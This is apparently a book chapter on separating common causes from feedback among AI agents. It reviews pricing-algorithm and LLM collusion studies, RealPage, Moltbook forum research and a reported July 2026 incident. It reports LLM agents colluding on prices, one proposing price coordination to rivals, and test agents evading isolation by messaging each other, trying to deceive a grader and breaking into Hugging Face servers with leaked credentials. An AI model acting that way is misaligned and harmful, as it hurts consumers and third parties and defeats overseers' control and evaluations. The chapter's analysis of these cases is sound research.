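Calvano and colleagues tested for such a scheme in a simulated market with two sellers. Each seller used *Q-learning*, a method that learns by trial and error which action pays best in each situation. The algorithm could choose among 15 prices, and the situation was the pair of prices charged in the previous period, so there were 15 × 15 = 225 situations. For each situation and each price, it stored an estimate Q of the long-run profit, which makes 3,375 numbers. After every period it updated one of them:

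new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit just earned + δ × best Q in the next situation)

In the main experiment, the learning rate α was 0.15 and the weight on future profit, δ, was 0.95. The algorithms chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest Q. Training ended once neither algorithm's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

To measure the outcome, Calvano and colleagues calculated how far profit had moved from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

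Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

On average, Δ was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

Calvano and colleagues next ran a deviation test. They let the two trained algorithms charge their usual prices, then forced one to cut its price for a single period. The other algorithm kept following the strategy it had learned, and the first returned to its own learned strategy in the next period. Costs and demand stayed the same throughout, so any change in the other algorithm's price had to be a reaction to the cut.

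When both algorithms had settled on the same price, that price was 1.78 in almost a fifth of cases. The cost was 1, the competitive price about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. After one algorithm was forced to cut its price, its rival lowered its own by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, and most punishments ended after five to seven periods. The algorithm that had cut its price lost 3–4% of its long-run profit on average. Across all starting prices, more than 95% of cuts were unprofitable.

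The rival's response alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because an ordinary competitor also responds to a lower price. From 1.78, the most profitable cut for a single period is to about 1.60. By the study's demand formula, a short-sighted seller, meaning one that cares only about the current period, would respond to 1.60 by charging about 1.53, which is almost what the algorithm charged. But the algorithm's response hardly depended on the size of the cut, which doesn't fit ordinary competition. After a small cut to 1.74, a short-sighted seller would charge about 1.59, but the algorithm still charged about 1.54. The seller that had made the small cut also lowered its price further, as if it expected the punishment. And a short-sighted seller would not have stayed at 1.78.

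Calvano and colleagues also removed the conditions needed for punishment. Algorithms with no memory of past prices can't punish a price cut, and their profit gains were small. When the discount factor δ was 0.35, so that future losses mattered little, the profit gain Δ fell to 16%. (Rounding to the nearest available price can by itself produce a gain of 12%.) The deviation test shows that the algorithms react to price cuts. These controls are at least as important, because they suggest that this ability to react keeps prices high.

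### High prices by mistake

Other algorithms have reached high prices without any such scheme. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which algorithms raised prices by restricting output, and did so even more strongly when they had no memory and gave no weight to the future. Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated traders who buy and sell a storable good, with an application to batteries, and argue that seeming collusion can come from too little exploration. An algorithm that stops experimenting early may never learn that undercutting its rival would be profitable.

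Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, let standard learning algorithms compete in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. One of them, UCB, learns only from its own profit and never uses the rival's price. Yet when two copies of UCB competed, prices were still 93% of the way from cost to the maximum after ten million periods. A likely reason is that UCB makes no random choices, so two copies that start alike try the same prices at the same time, and neither gets data on what it would earn by undercutting the other.

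Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) accept in their reply, *Algorithmic Collusion*, that such "spurious" collusion exists, even in markets where real collusion is impossible. They argue that whether algorithms reach it or learn genuine punishment strategies depends on how much and in what way the algorithms explore. In the 2020 study they had already checked whether each algorithm could have earned more against the other's final strategy. In about half of the sessions neither could, and in the rest the shortfall was usually below half a percent.

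The objection doesn't refute the 2020 result, but it means that nobody can infer retaliation from high prices alone. The cause of the high prices also affects whether they are likely to last. A firm that notices its algorithm is earning less than it could will probably replace it, and the high prices may then disappear. If the algorithm is already choosing the best reply to its rival, the firm has no such reason to change it.

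High prices can also be temporary. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB ended near the competitive price, but pairings of algorithms that learned only from their own results typically took about 600,000 periods to get there. An investigator who looked after 10,000 periods would have seen high prices in markets that later became competitive. The Q-learning algorithms were also slow. With typical settings, they took about 850,000 periods to settle, or 97 years for a shop that changes its prices hourly. Calvano and colleagues note that prices started to rise much earlier, but they treat the time scale as an open problem.

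### German petrol stations with and without a rival

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how it affected stations' margins, the price of fuel minus its cost. They didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden, lasting changes in pricing behaviour typical of automated pricing. Most of these changes happened around the time the software spread.

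Comparing stations that adopted pricing software with those that didn't could mislead, because a station may buy software for reasons that also affect its margin, such as a new rival nearby. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions by each brand's headquarters to predict whether its stations would adopt. They assumed that a brand's decision to buy software has little to do with conditions on any one street.

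Assad and co-authors gave these estimates in a 2020 version of the study:

| Local market | Change in margins after adoption |
|---|---|
| Only one station | No increase |
| More than one station | +9% |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | +28% |

The stations without a local rival are the most useful part of the design. If the software had raised margins only by forecasting demand better, margins at these stations should have risen too. A rise in demand or a change in the price of crude oil would normally have affected them as well. But margins rose only where there was another station to react to, and in markets with two stations, only when both had adopted the software.

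But a shared software supplier would produce the same table. If two neighbouring stations buy software that coordinates their prices, their margins rise only when both use it, and a station with no neighbour gains nothing. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), by two of the study's authors, discusses this possibility, in which the software company is the hub and its customers are the spokes. To tell the two explanations apart, an investigator would need to know which product each station used and what data that product received.

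The estimates have other weaknesses. Some breaks in pricing behaviour may have come from a new manager or a change in brand policy rather than from software. The headquarters' decision is a good predictor only if it affects a station's margin solely through the software, but a brand that automates its pricing may well also decide to charge more wherever it has competitors. Stations without rivals may also differ from the others in relevant ways, for example if most are in villages where prices were already close to the most drivers would pay. None of these problems easily explains why adoption by one of two stations had no effect. The study still shows that it matters whether a rival also uses software, but it does not establish how.

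### Language models that worry about price wars

A language model can set prices without a training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 into almost the same simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each run lasted only 300 periods. In every period, each agent received both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit for the last 100 periods, along with its own earlier notes. It then wrote new notes and chose a price. The agents could not send each other messages.

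Fish and colleagues compared two instructions for a pricing agent, both of which told it to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies. P1 repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, while P2 mentioned that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. In 21 runs with each instruction, prices ended above the competitive level under both, but P1 led to much higher prices and near-monopoly profits.

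To find out why, Fish and colleagues looked first at the agents' notes. Of 88,419 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. P1 agents wrote about 60% of them. But a model's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong, so this is only a correlation.

They then ran counterfactual simulations. They reset a simulation to an early period and replaced the agent's notes with one sentence, such as advice to avoid drastic price cuts that could start a price war. Everything else stayed the same. Across 3,024 cases using three such sentences, the next price was 0.039 higher on average, about 9% of the gap between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92.

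The procedure also erased the agent's other notes, but a second experiment makes it unlikely that this caused the price rise. Fish and colleagues made the same deletions but inserted sentences about undercutting the competitor, and prices fell by 0.038. The deletions can't explain both this fall and the earlier rise.

Fish and colleagues showed that the agents keep prices up partly because they predict a price war. This does not establish that the rival would start one. Two copies of one model might both make this prediction because of their training, and charge high prices without reacting to each other. Their shared training would then be a common cause of the high prices.

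The prices provide some evidence that the agents reacted to each other. Under P1, when the rival's price was 10 cents lower, the agent's next price was about 1 cent lower. Under P2, the effect was about a fifth as large. This is weaker evidence than a deviation test would give, because no one forced the rival to change its price, and two agents that explore in similar ways may lower their prices together without reacting to each other. Pairing agents with different instructions gave better evidence. A P1 agent charged less against a P2 agent than against another P1 agent, so it was responding to its opponent. The P2 agent charged less than the P1 agent and earned more profit.

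In theory, a seller that cares less about the future has less to fear from retaliation and should compete harder. When Fish and colleagues added to the P2 instructions that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later, however, the average price barely moved, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' plans discussed price wars 1.7 times as often. Mentioning the future, even to play it down, may have made the agents think about it more. An investigator who edits a prompt to remove a suspected cause therefore has to check that the edit removed it.

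In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a model released two years after the original runs. With P1, average profit was 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, well below what GPT-4 reached with the same instruction but still far above the competitive level.

### Hiding the rival's price

If sellers keep prices high by reacting to each other, removing what they react to should lower prices. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open model, by varying one feature of the market at a time.

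| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on the rival's past prices than the other | 7% |
| One large and one small model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Restricting one agent's data removed about two thirds of the price increase, which suggests that the high prices did not come only from a shared belief that high prices are good. Using models of different sizes hardly changed the final price. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed, although they took longer to get there. Relying on variety alone to prevent such outcomes is therefore risky. The results for larger groups are harder to interpret, because prices first rose with a third seller and then fell.

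In Keppo and colleagues' study, pairs of short-sighted agents priced competitively, whereas Fish and colleagues' instruction about earlier profits had no effect. Keppo and colleagues described patience as the time horizon over which an agent should maximise profit, and first checked that agents responded to this horizon as theory predicts. The difference in wording may explain the conflicting results, but the two studies also used different models.

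Bichler and colleagues distinguished the information an agent receives from the form of its answer. In one setup, a language model received the full list of past prices, including the rival's, and chose one price each period. Prices stayed high even though the cheaper seller got every customer. In another setup, the model received a summary of past results and gave a probability for each possible price, and the software used those probabilities for the next 25 periods. Prices then fell close to the competitive level.

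They changed these features one at a time in a market where products differ somewhat, as in Fish and colleagues' experiments. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices high. Hiding the rival's price or summarising the history had the largest effects of any single change. Each version had only five runs, and results varied widely, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The share of agents' notes that discussed the rival in terms such as avoiding a price war fell from 96–99% with full histories and visible rival prices to 3–6% with summaries and hidden prices.

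Hiding a rival's price from an agent may not remove all feedback, because the agent's own sales also reveal something about the rival. In one pairing, an agent that couldn't see its rival's price still learned to raise its own until it was just below the rival's. Each time it sold nothing, it in effect found out that the rival was cheaper.

Feedback can also raise prices without punishment. Bichler and colleagues paired a language model with a simple rule that raised its price one step after a sale and lowered it one step otherwise. From the third period on, the model charged the same price as the rule. Because the two shared the customers, the rule made a sale every period and raised its price again, and the model followed. By period 21, both prices had reached the maximum. This was a single run, but the mechanism resembles the one behind the book about flies. A deviation test that checked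 only for retaliation might miss it.

If agents can send messages, an investigator may not need a test, because the audit trail may contain a proposal to coordinate prices. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes such a case, which the company Andon Labs reported in February 2026. In a simulated vending-machine business, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to rival agents and later noted that its price coordination had worked. Asking a model about its intentions in advance is much less useful. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not.

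### RealPage and the landlords who shared its software

RealPage, an American company, sells software that landlords use to set rents. In 2022 a ProPublica investigation found that it was helping landlords decide rents in a way that legal experts said could have the effects of a cartel. The US Justice Department and several states later sued RealPage and some large landlords. According to Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026), they alleged that RealPage collected nonpublic information from landlords and ran it through its software to align their prices.

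Shared software can raise rents in at least two ways. First, the program may limit how far it recommends lowering a rent when flats stand empty. This limit is a common cause that keeps rents up for all the program's customers, even if no landlord's data ever affects another landlord's recommendation. Second, the program may use landlord A's confidential rents in its recommendation for landlord B, then use B's new rent in its next recommendation for A. The software is then also the channel for a feedback loop, even though each landlord sees only a recommendation from outside. In both cases, rents rise together and a landlord can truthfully say that it never spoke to a competitor.

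RealPage settled with the U.S. Department of Justice in November 2025. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes the settlement as banning the use of competitively sensitive information in the software to set rents and ending practices that align prices. ProPublica reports that the company must also remove or redesign features that restrict rent decreases. According to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), RealPage may not use competitors' confidential data when the software calculates a rent, or data from active leases to train the underlying models. The first of these two restrictions cuts a fast feedback loop, in which one landlord's rent can affect another's next recommendation, and the second cuts a slower loop that runs through the model's training.

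A federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The case against RealPage ended without a trial, so no court had to decide how much of any rent increase came from shared data, from shared features and from a shortage of flats. The case against other defendants continued into the summer. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026), the landlord Willow Bridge agrees to terms without admitting anything.

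Keppo and colleagues see their experiment with unequal data as support for the theory behind the case, since restricting data lowered prices. The experiment supports the claim that shared data can affect prices, but we can't tell from simulated agents how much it affected rents in a particular city.

Someone with access to the software could test that more directly with a version of the deviation test. They would take the inputs from a past day, lower only one landlord's confidential rents and recalculate the recommendations for the other landlords. If those changed, the software was passing one landlord's decisions on to others. Switching off the limits on rent decreases would measure the effect of the shared features in the same way. The settlement provides for a court-appointed monitor, for three years according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental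 price fixing* (2025). These recalculations would cover only the software's recommendations. To estimate the effect on tenants, an investigator would also need to know how often landlords followed the recommendations and what they would have charged without them.

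## Human prompting and agent behaviour on Moltbook

Moltbook is a web forum where only AI agents are meant to write. It opened at the end of January 2026. Much like on Reddit, agents post, comment and vote in topic-based communities, while people watch. Within three days, more than 150,000 agents had registered. Some announced a religion called Crustafarianism. Others discussed whether they were conscious, declared humanity obsolete or claimed to have a secret language. Outsiders can read nearly everything on the forum, but unlike the economists who study pricing agents, they can't rerun events with one thing changed.

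A theme on Moltbook can come from human prompting, agents influencing one another, something the agents have in common, or a combination of these. If the group includes only the agents, an owner's instruction to found a religion is an external shock. If other agents read about the religion and start preaching it, that is contagion. If thousands of agents write about consciousness because they follow the same instructions or run on similar models, their posts have a common cause.

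The agents run on OpenClaw, a program that owners install on their own computers. The owner writes a file that describes the agent's personality, and Moltbook supplies another with instructions for using the forum. At fixed intervals, known as the heartbeat, the agent reads the forum and decides whether to post. The owner can also tell it to post at any time. In the first days, anyone could post under any agent's name without running an agent, because the forum's database was open. Wiz, the security company that found the open database, also found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents.

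### A fingerprint in the gaps between posts

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to tell prompted agents from independent ones by the times of their posts. The data cover the forum's first fourteen days, with 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents. Li reasoned that an agent left to its heartbeat posts at regular intervals, while a person prompts it at odd times. The *coefficient of variation* (CoV) measures how irregular the gaps between an author's posts are:

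CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

Li left out comments because an agent can respond immediately when another agent mentions it. Li could classify only the 9,838 authors (18% of the total) who had at least five posts.

| CoV | Li's interpretation | Share of classified authors |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

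The upper threshold is a CoV of 1, the value expected if an author posts at random moments, each independent of the last, so that the standard deviation of the gaps equals their average. A higher value means that posts bunch together more than they would by chance. A person's prompts could cause this, but so could self-exciting posting, as in a Hawkes process. *MoltNet* (2026), a study of 148,000 agents over a month, found that agents posted more after their posts had received many upvotes. An agent that reacts to other agents in this way would have a higher CoV and look more human-influenced.

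Researchers in other fields treat bursts as ambiguous too. *Decentralised Federated Learning over Temporal Networks* (2026) models self-excitation and independent but very uneven gaps between events as separate sources of bursty timing. *Toward Temporal Realism in City-Scale Crisis Response Simulation using LLM Agents* (2026) found signs of self-excitation in about 80% of the individuals with bursty activity in crisis response records.

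Even an agent that follows its schedule exactly can have a high CoV. Suppose it wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time. The number of cycles between posts then has a mean of 1/p and a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p, so the CoV is √(1 − p). This is below 0.5 only if the agent posts more than three quarters of the times it wakes. Other schedules produce higher CoVs, although nobody prompts any of the agents in this table.

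| Behaviour of an unprompted agent | CoV | Li's class |
|---|---|---|
| Posts every four hours | 0 | Autonomous |
| Wakes every four hours, posts half the time | 0.71 | Unclear |
| Posts every four hours for ten days, with one 44-hour break | 1.17 | Human-influenced |
| Posts every four hours for two days, then every half hour for five | 1.12 | Human-influenced |
| Wakes every four hours and writes three posts a minute apart | 1.40 | Human-influenced |

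The third and fourth rows correspond to real events. Li reports that the forum was offline for 44 hours at the start of February. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 5 February Moltbook changed its instructions so that agents checked the forum every 30 minutes instead of every four hours. Li removed gaps shorter than one second but describes no correction for either event.

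A low CoV doesn't prove that an agent is acting independently either. An owner can tell an agent in its personality file to preach a religion, and the agent will then do so on schedule. Li accepts that an owner might have an agent post advertising at regular intervals. Timing can at best show when a person intervened, and that person may have chosen the subject long before.

Li compared the CoV with two other possible signs of human influence: promotional or forced-sounding language, and the kind of Twitter account the owner had. The CoV had almost no association with either (0.04 in both cases, on a scale from 0 to 1). Li concludes that the signs capture different aspects of human influence, but the same result would appear if the CoV didn't measure human influence at all.

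Zerhoudi and colleagues used the same statistic and drew the opposite conclusion. Among the 100 busiest agents still active in March, 99 had irregular timing, which they took as a sign of automation. The busiest agent had posted or commented 58,995 times, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Both results can be correct, since Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments as well as posts, but together the results show that irregular timing alone can't distinguish a person from a script.

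### Six themes and their first authors

Li also traced six themes to their origins. For each theme, Li used a keyword search to find the earliest post or comment, looked up its author's CoV, and compared how common the theme was before and after the shutdown.

| Theme | First author's timing | Decline after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
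| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| "My human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret language | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li stresses that no theme began with a clearly autonomous agent. But only four of the first authors could be classified, and only 15.3% of all classified authors counted as autonomous. A random sample of four classified authors would include no autonomous ones about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51), and at least three with irregular timing 39% of the time. So even if the CoV worked perfectly, this result would be weak evidence that people started the themes.

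Li classified hostility to humans as human-seeded because it declined after the shutdown. Under Li's rules, any theme that became less than half as common counted as human-seeded, whoever had posted it first. Li reasoned that people had to reconnect their agents after the shutdown, so themes that depended on human involvement faded. But the size of a decline doesn't identify its cause. Fads also fade without a shutdown, and the population was changing quickly, with more than 37,000 of the 55,932 authors first posting after 5 February. References to "my human" declined more than Crustafarianism did, yet Li attributes that phrase to Moltbook's instruction file, which suggested that agents share something they had helped "your human" with.

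The keyword search is also a problem because Li's keywords for consciousness included "awareness" and "existence". The earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, and later authors may never have read it.

Correctly identifying a theme's first author shows how the theme started, but not how it spread. Suppose a person dictated the founding post of Crustafarianism. If a thousand agents then read it and joined in, nearly all of the movement would be amplification. If the same person instead dictated a thousand posts, none of it would be, even though the first post would be the same.

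Li found that, on average, 91% of the material on these themes consisted of new posts rather than replies, and interprets this as broadcasting by people rather than conversation among agents. But contagion through the forum's feed would produce the same pattern, because an agent that reads about Crustafarianism during one heartbeat and writes its own post about it also adds a new post.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence against contagion in *Mind Viruses*. They looked for ideas that agents passed on to one another on Moltbook, and found several attempts to spread such ideas but no evidence that any had been very successful. They also built a local copy of the forum and tried to evolve messages that agents would repost. This failed, although the same procedure had produced messages that spread in direct conversations. The agents were more suspicious of a social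 network, and unrelated posts diluted the message.

Agents did influence one another within individual discussions. *MoltNet* found more conflict in the replies when a discussion began with hostile posts. Divisive topics may explain some of this, since they could provoke both the hostile posts and the later replies.

### Who came back first

Li relies mainly on the shutdown to validate the CoV. Moltbook had to go offline when its open database was discovered, and it had reset every agent's access key by the time it returned on 3 February. Li treats the shutdown and reset as a natural experiment because they should have affected scheduled and human-run agents differently. But Li gives two incompatible accounts of what happened next.

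| | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Period | First six hours after the restart | 3–6 February |
| Result | 87.7% of authors had irregular timing | 47.9% of authors had regular timing, up from 9.2% before |
| Who returned first | Human-run agents | Scheduled agents |
| Li's reason | Scheduled agents had to wait until their owners noticed and reconnected them | Scheduled agents needed no manual reconfiguration |

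If the forum reset every key, as Li says, scheduled agents needed their owners too, so the second account's reason is wrong.

The percentages may still both be correct, because they cover different periods and probably use different calculations. The 47.9% comes from an analysis of three-day windows. If Li recalculated the CoV within each window, the gaps for 3–6 February wouldn't include the shutdown. The 87.7% appears to use each author's complete record, so anyone who posted both before and after the shutdown has one very long gap. That gap can push the CoV above 1 even for an agent that otherwise posts perfectly regularly. Most authors who returned within six hours had probably posted before the shutdown, so the shutdown may have made them look human-run. Li also compares the 87.7% with an overall figure of 36.9%, although the main results put the share of irregular authors at 54.8%.

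The remaining finding is that the mix of active authors changed around the restart. This doesn't validate the CoV or show who came back first. The shutdown also couldn't have separated human prompting from feedback among agents, because it interrupted both. Blocking owners' messages while the agents continued to read one another would have been more useful.

Even the dates of the shutdown are uncertain. Li puts its start on both 31 January and 1 February, and only the later date gives a shutdown of 44 hours. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) uses an archive that has no comments between the morning of 31 January and early on 2 February, but contains 38,166 posts from the same interval. The archive's comments resume on 2 February, when the forum was supposedly offline. Li's data also include 101 comments from that day, made by four accounts. Without an independent record of when the forum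 was running, nobody can be sure how complete the shutdown was.

### Four accounts and a third of the comments

Those four accounts, named EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, are Li's best evidence of human control. They wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4% of those Li had collected by 5 February. Nearly all of their comments with a usable timestamp were posted on that day. When two or more of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li infers that one operator ran a script that worked through a list of posts, leaving a comment from each account.

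Such an operator would be a common cause, although a model that looks only at timing could easily mistake the pattern for contagion.

Independent programs that watch the same list of new posts could also comment at nearly the same time. Li found that the four accounts' comments were more varied than those of ordinary commenters, and that comments from different accounts were no more alike than comments from the same account. This doesn't fit one person using one template. The timing makes a shared script likely, but only login records or the script itself could confirm it.

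The figure of a third covers only the comments Li collected, which were 11.6% of the roughly 3.86 million that Moltbook counted in the fourteen days, so the accounts' share of all comments is unknown. After 5 February, their share of the collected comments dropped to 0.5%. Li attributes the drop to action by the platform, but had also switched from trying to collect every comment to collecting a selection.

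Ownership records don't establish how common such operators were. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 Twitter accounts linked to agents, almost all with exactly one agent each, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But one person can open many Twitter accounts, and 71% of the linked ones had neither a profile picture nor a description. Wiz's figures imply an average of 88 agents per person.

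### Instructions that every agent read

The forum's instruction file is a third possible cause, besides owners and other agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 archived versions of the file and compared the agents' behaviour before and after six changes. This comparison is a more specific test than the shutdown, because each change altered a known instruction while the agents kept running.

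| Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| 8 February: limits on an agent's first day | New agents' first-day actions fell by 88% |
| 14 February: no cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Such posts fell by 83% |
| About 1 March: no posting "just because it's been a while" | Posts fell by 48% |

The first two effects are less clear than they look. The February limit allowed three posts on the first day, but new agents still averaged 3.57, so the forum can't have enforced it consistently. Almost all of the fall was in comments, and in the same week agents across the forum switched from commenting to mass posting. Cryptocurrency promotion in the main community declined mostly because all posting there dropped by about 80%. Its share of posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%.

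The new instruction could explain the March result, but Zerhoudi and colleagues had only four days of data after the change, and Moltbook had rewritten the rest of the checklist at the same time. Comparing agents that had already fetched the new file with agents that hadn't would be a stronger test.

Where agents posted is stronger evidence that the instructions influenced them. Every example of how to post named the community "general", and 63% of all posts went there, even though agents could choose among 5,400 communities. Thousands of agents can therefore do the same thing without copying one another or being individually told to by their owners.

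### Studies of origin and studies of pattern

Most other research on Moltbook describes what the activity looks like, not who started it. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from the platform's first eight months. A few posts attracted enormous numbers of comments while most attracted hardly any, and a ten-hour-old post received new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. Human forums show similar patterns, so we can't use them to tell whether people or agents were behind the posts.

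Eziz measured how long conversations last, which bears on the strength of feedback. Only about 10% of comments received a direct reply within an hour, and half of all replies came in under five seconds. A comment directly below a post drew 0.15 replies on average. If we treat that as a rough branching ratio, chains of replies died out almost immediately. This ratio doesn't cover agents that read one post and then write another, so it can't rule out contagion through the feed. Eziz also found no strong four-hour rhythm across the forum, but this isn't evidence against the heartbeat, because agents that each wake every four hours at different times would produce no such rhythm.

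In *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*, Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) studied the network of who comments on whom and found that a core of 0.9% of accounts held much of it together. Removing accounts at random did little damage, but removing those that commented on the most other accounts broke the network apart. This finding could help a platform decide which accounts to block during an outbreak, but it doesn't show whether the core consists of influential agents or of scripts like the one that probably ran the four accounts.

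Two studies come closer to the question of origin, but neither can answer it. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) considers the religion-themed posts and concludes that the balance between prompting and autonomy "cannot be resolved from public traces alone". *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (Cha and Kim, 2026) examines posts from April and May 2026 that made strong claims about AI agents as a group, such as claims about their rights or the threats they face. Only 26 of 227 authors wrote any such posts, and two of them wrote 44% of the posts. This rules out a movement shared by the whole forum, although the count is rough, because a second AI model agreed on only 19 of 50 posts that the first had labelled as strong claims. The two authors' owners may have asked for such posts, or their models may have produced them unasked. Cha and Kim point out that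 their data would look the same either way.

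## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. About 700 of those joined the attack, although no human had told them to. Investigators later obtained the messages and the agents' own records, so they could often see what an agent had read before it acted, which nobody studying Moltbook could do.

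The first public account was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which came out on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the break-in with its own agents. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 events and used AI agents to analyse them. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked with more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning.

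METR's team answered seven questions it had agreed on with OpenAI. None of them was about whether the cause lay inside or outside the group of agents, so sorting the evidence that way is an interpretation, not a finding by METR or OpenAI.

### Deceiving a check that didn't exist

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string, called the flag. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It blocked internet access but let the agents install software through Artifactory, an internal service they all shared.

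OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of these agents on 7 July. By the evening of 8 July, one of them, which later named itself PHASEONE10841, had concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed traces of other agents in Artifactory, and at about 23:00 UTC it left a request for help where they might find it. Others replied, and the place where they left their messages became a message board.

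Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. Submitting it would have earned full marks, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had obtained the flag. But some agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would check this. The agents spent days trying to deceive the grader, and some hoped to find information about it on Hugging Face.

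On 10 July an agent called 38148c found leaked Hugging Face login credentials and posted them on the board. Early the next morning it discovered a weakness that exposed private data on Hugging Face's servers. Another agent reproduced the finding and shared it, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they then ran their own commands on dozens of servers. Hugging Face shut out the last of them on 13 July.

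For Hugging Face, all of this was an external shock. Its logs recorded what the agents did on its servers but not the messages that had led them there. To find out why the agents acted together, it makes more sense to draw the boundary around the agents that OpenAI launched from 7 July. The messages then fall inside the boundary, while the agents' tasks, the shared service and OpenAI's decisions to start or stop runs are external causes.

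### Unsolvable tasks and new batches of agents

The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks can't be solved with the intended flaw, but OpenAI counted only 198 tasks, or 22%, that no model had ever solved. A likely explanation is that OpenAI's grader checked only the flag, so a model that obtained it another way would have passed.

Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, OpenAI found that 93% were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

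(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

The impossible tasks were a common cause because they led many agents, separately, to look for another way to pass. Artifactory was one of the few places where they could look. OpenAI also found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to use the board. These agents may have become more desperate, or they may have had more time to come across other agents' messages.

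OpenAI also increased activity by launching more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. Messages per hour peaked on 11 July. More agents write more messages even if none influences another. An investigator who fitted a self-exciting model to the message times without including the launches would therefore mistake part of the increase for feedback, as with the busy and quiet factory shifts.

The decline is equally hard to interpret. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including agents from two batches that had started at different times. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. The rise and fall of the curve partly reflect when runs started and stopped, so its shape is weak evidence of where the burst came from.

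The agents faced a similar puzzle: the isolated computers they worked on sometimes crashed and returned to an earlier state, often many within a short time. Some agents blamed a lack of memory, until others reported resets with hardly any memory in use. Another agent thought the resets followed a schedule, but the next wave didn't come when it had predicted. Agents then built automatic logs to collect better data. METR found weak evidence that the agents' own tampering had caused some of the resets.

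Another outside condition was the bare test environment. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model attacks surrounding systems during ExploitGym. It found that adding the instructions and software that customers normally get could reduce the rate to less than a hundredth of its level without them, even though the tasks stayed the same. But this is a favourable result, and it may not apply to the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI had by then withdrawn from research use.

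### What spread on the board

Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. PHASEONE10841 concluded that many agents had discovered messaging simultaneously. METR thinks the others had instead mostly found PHASEONE10841's message and copied the idea. If so, PHASEONE10841 started the contagion and mistook it for the effect of a common cause.

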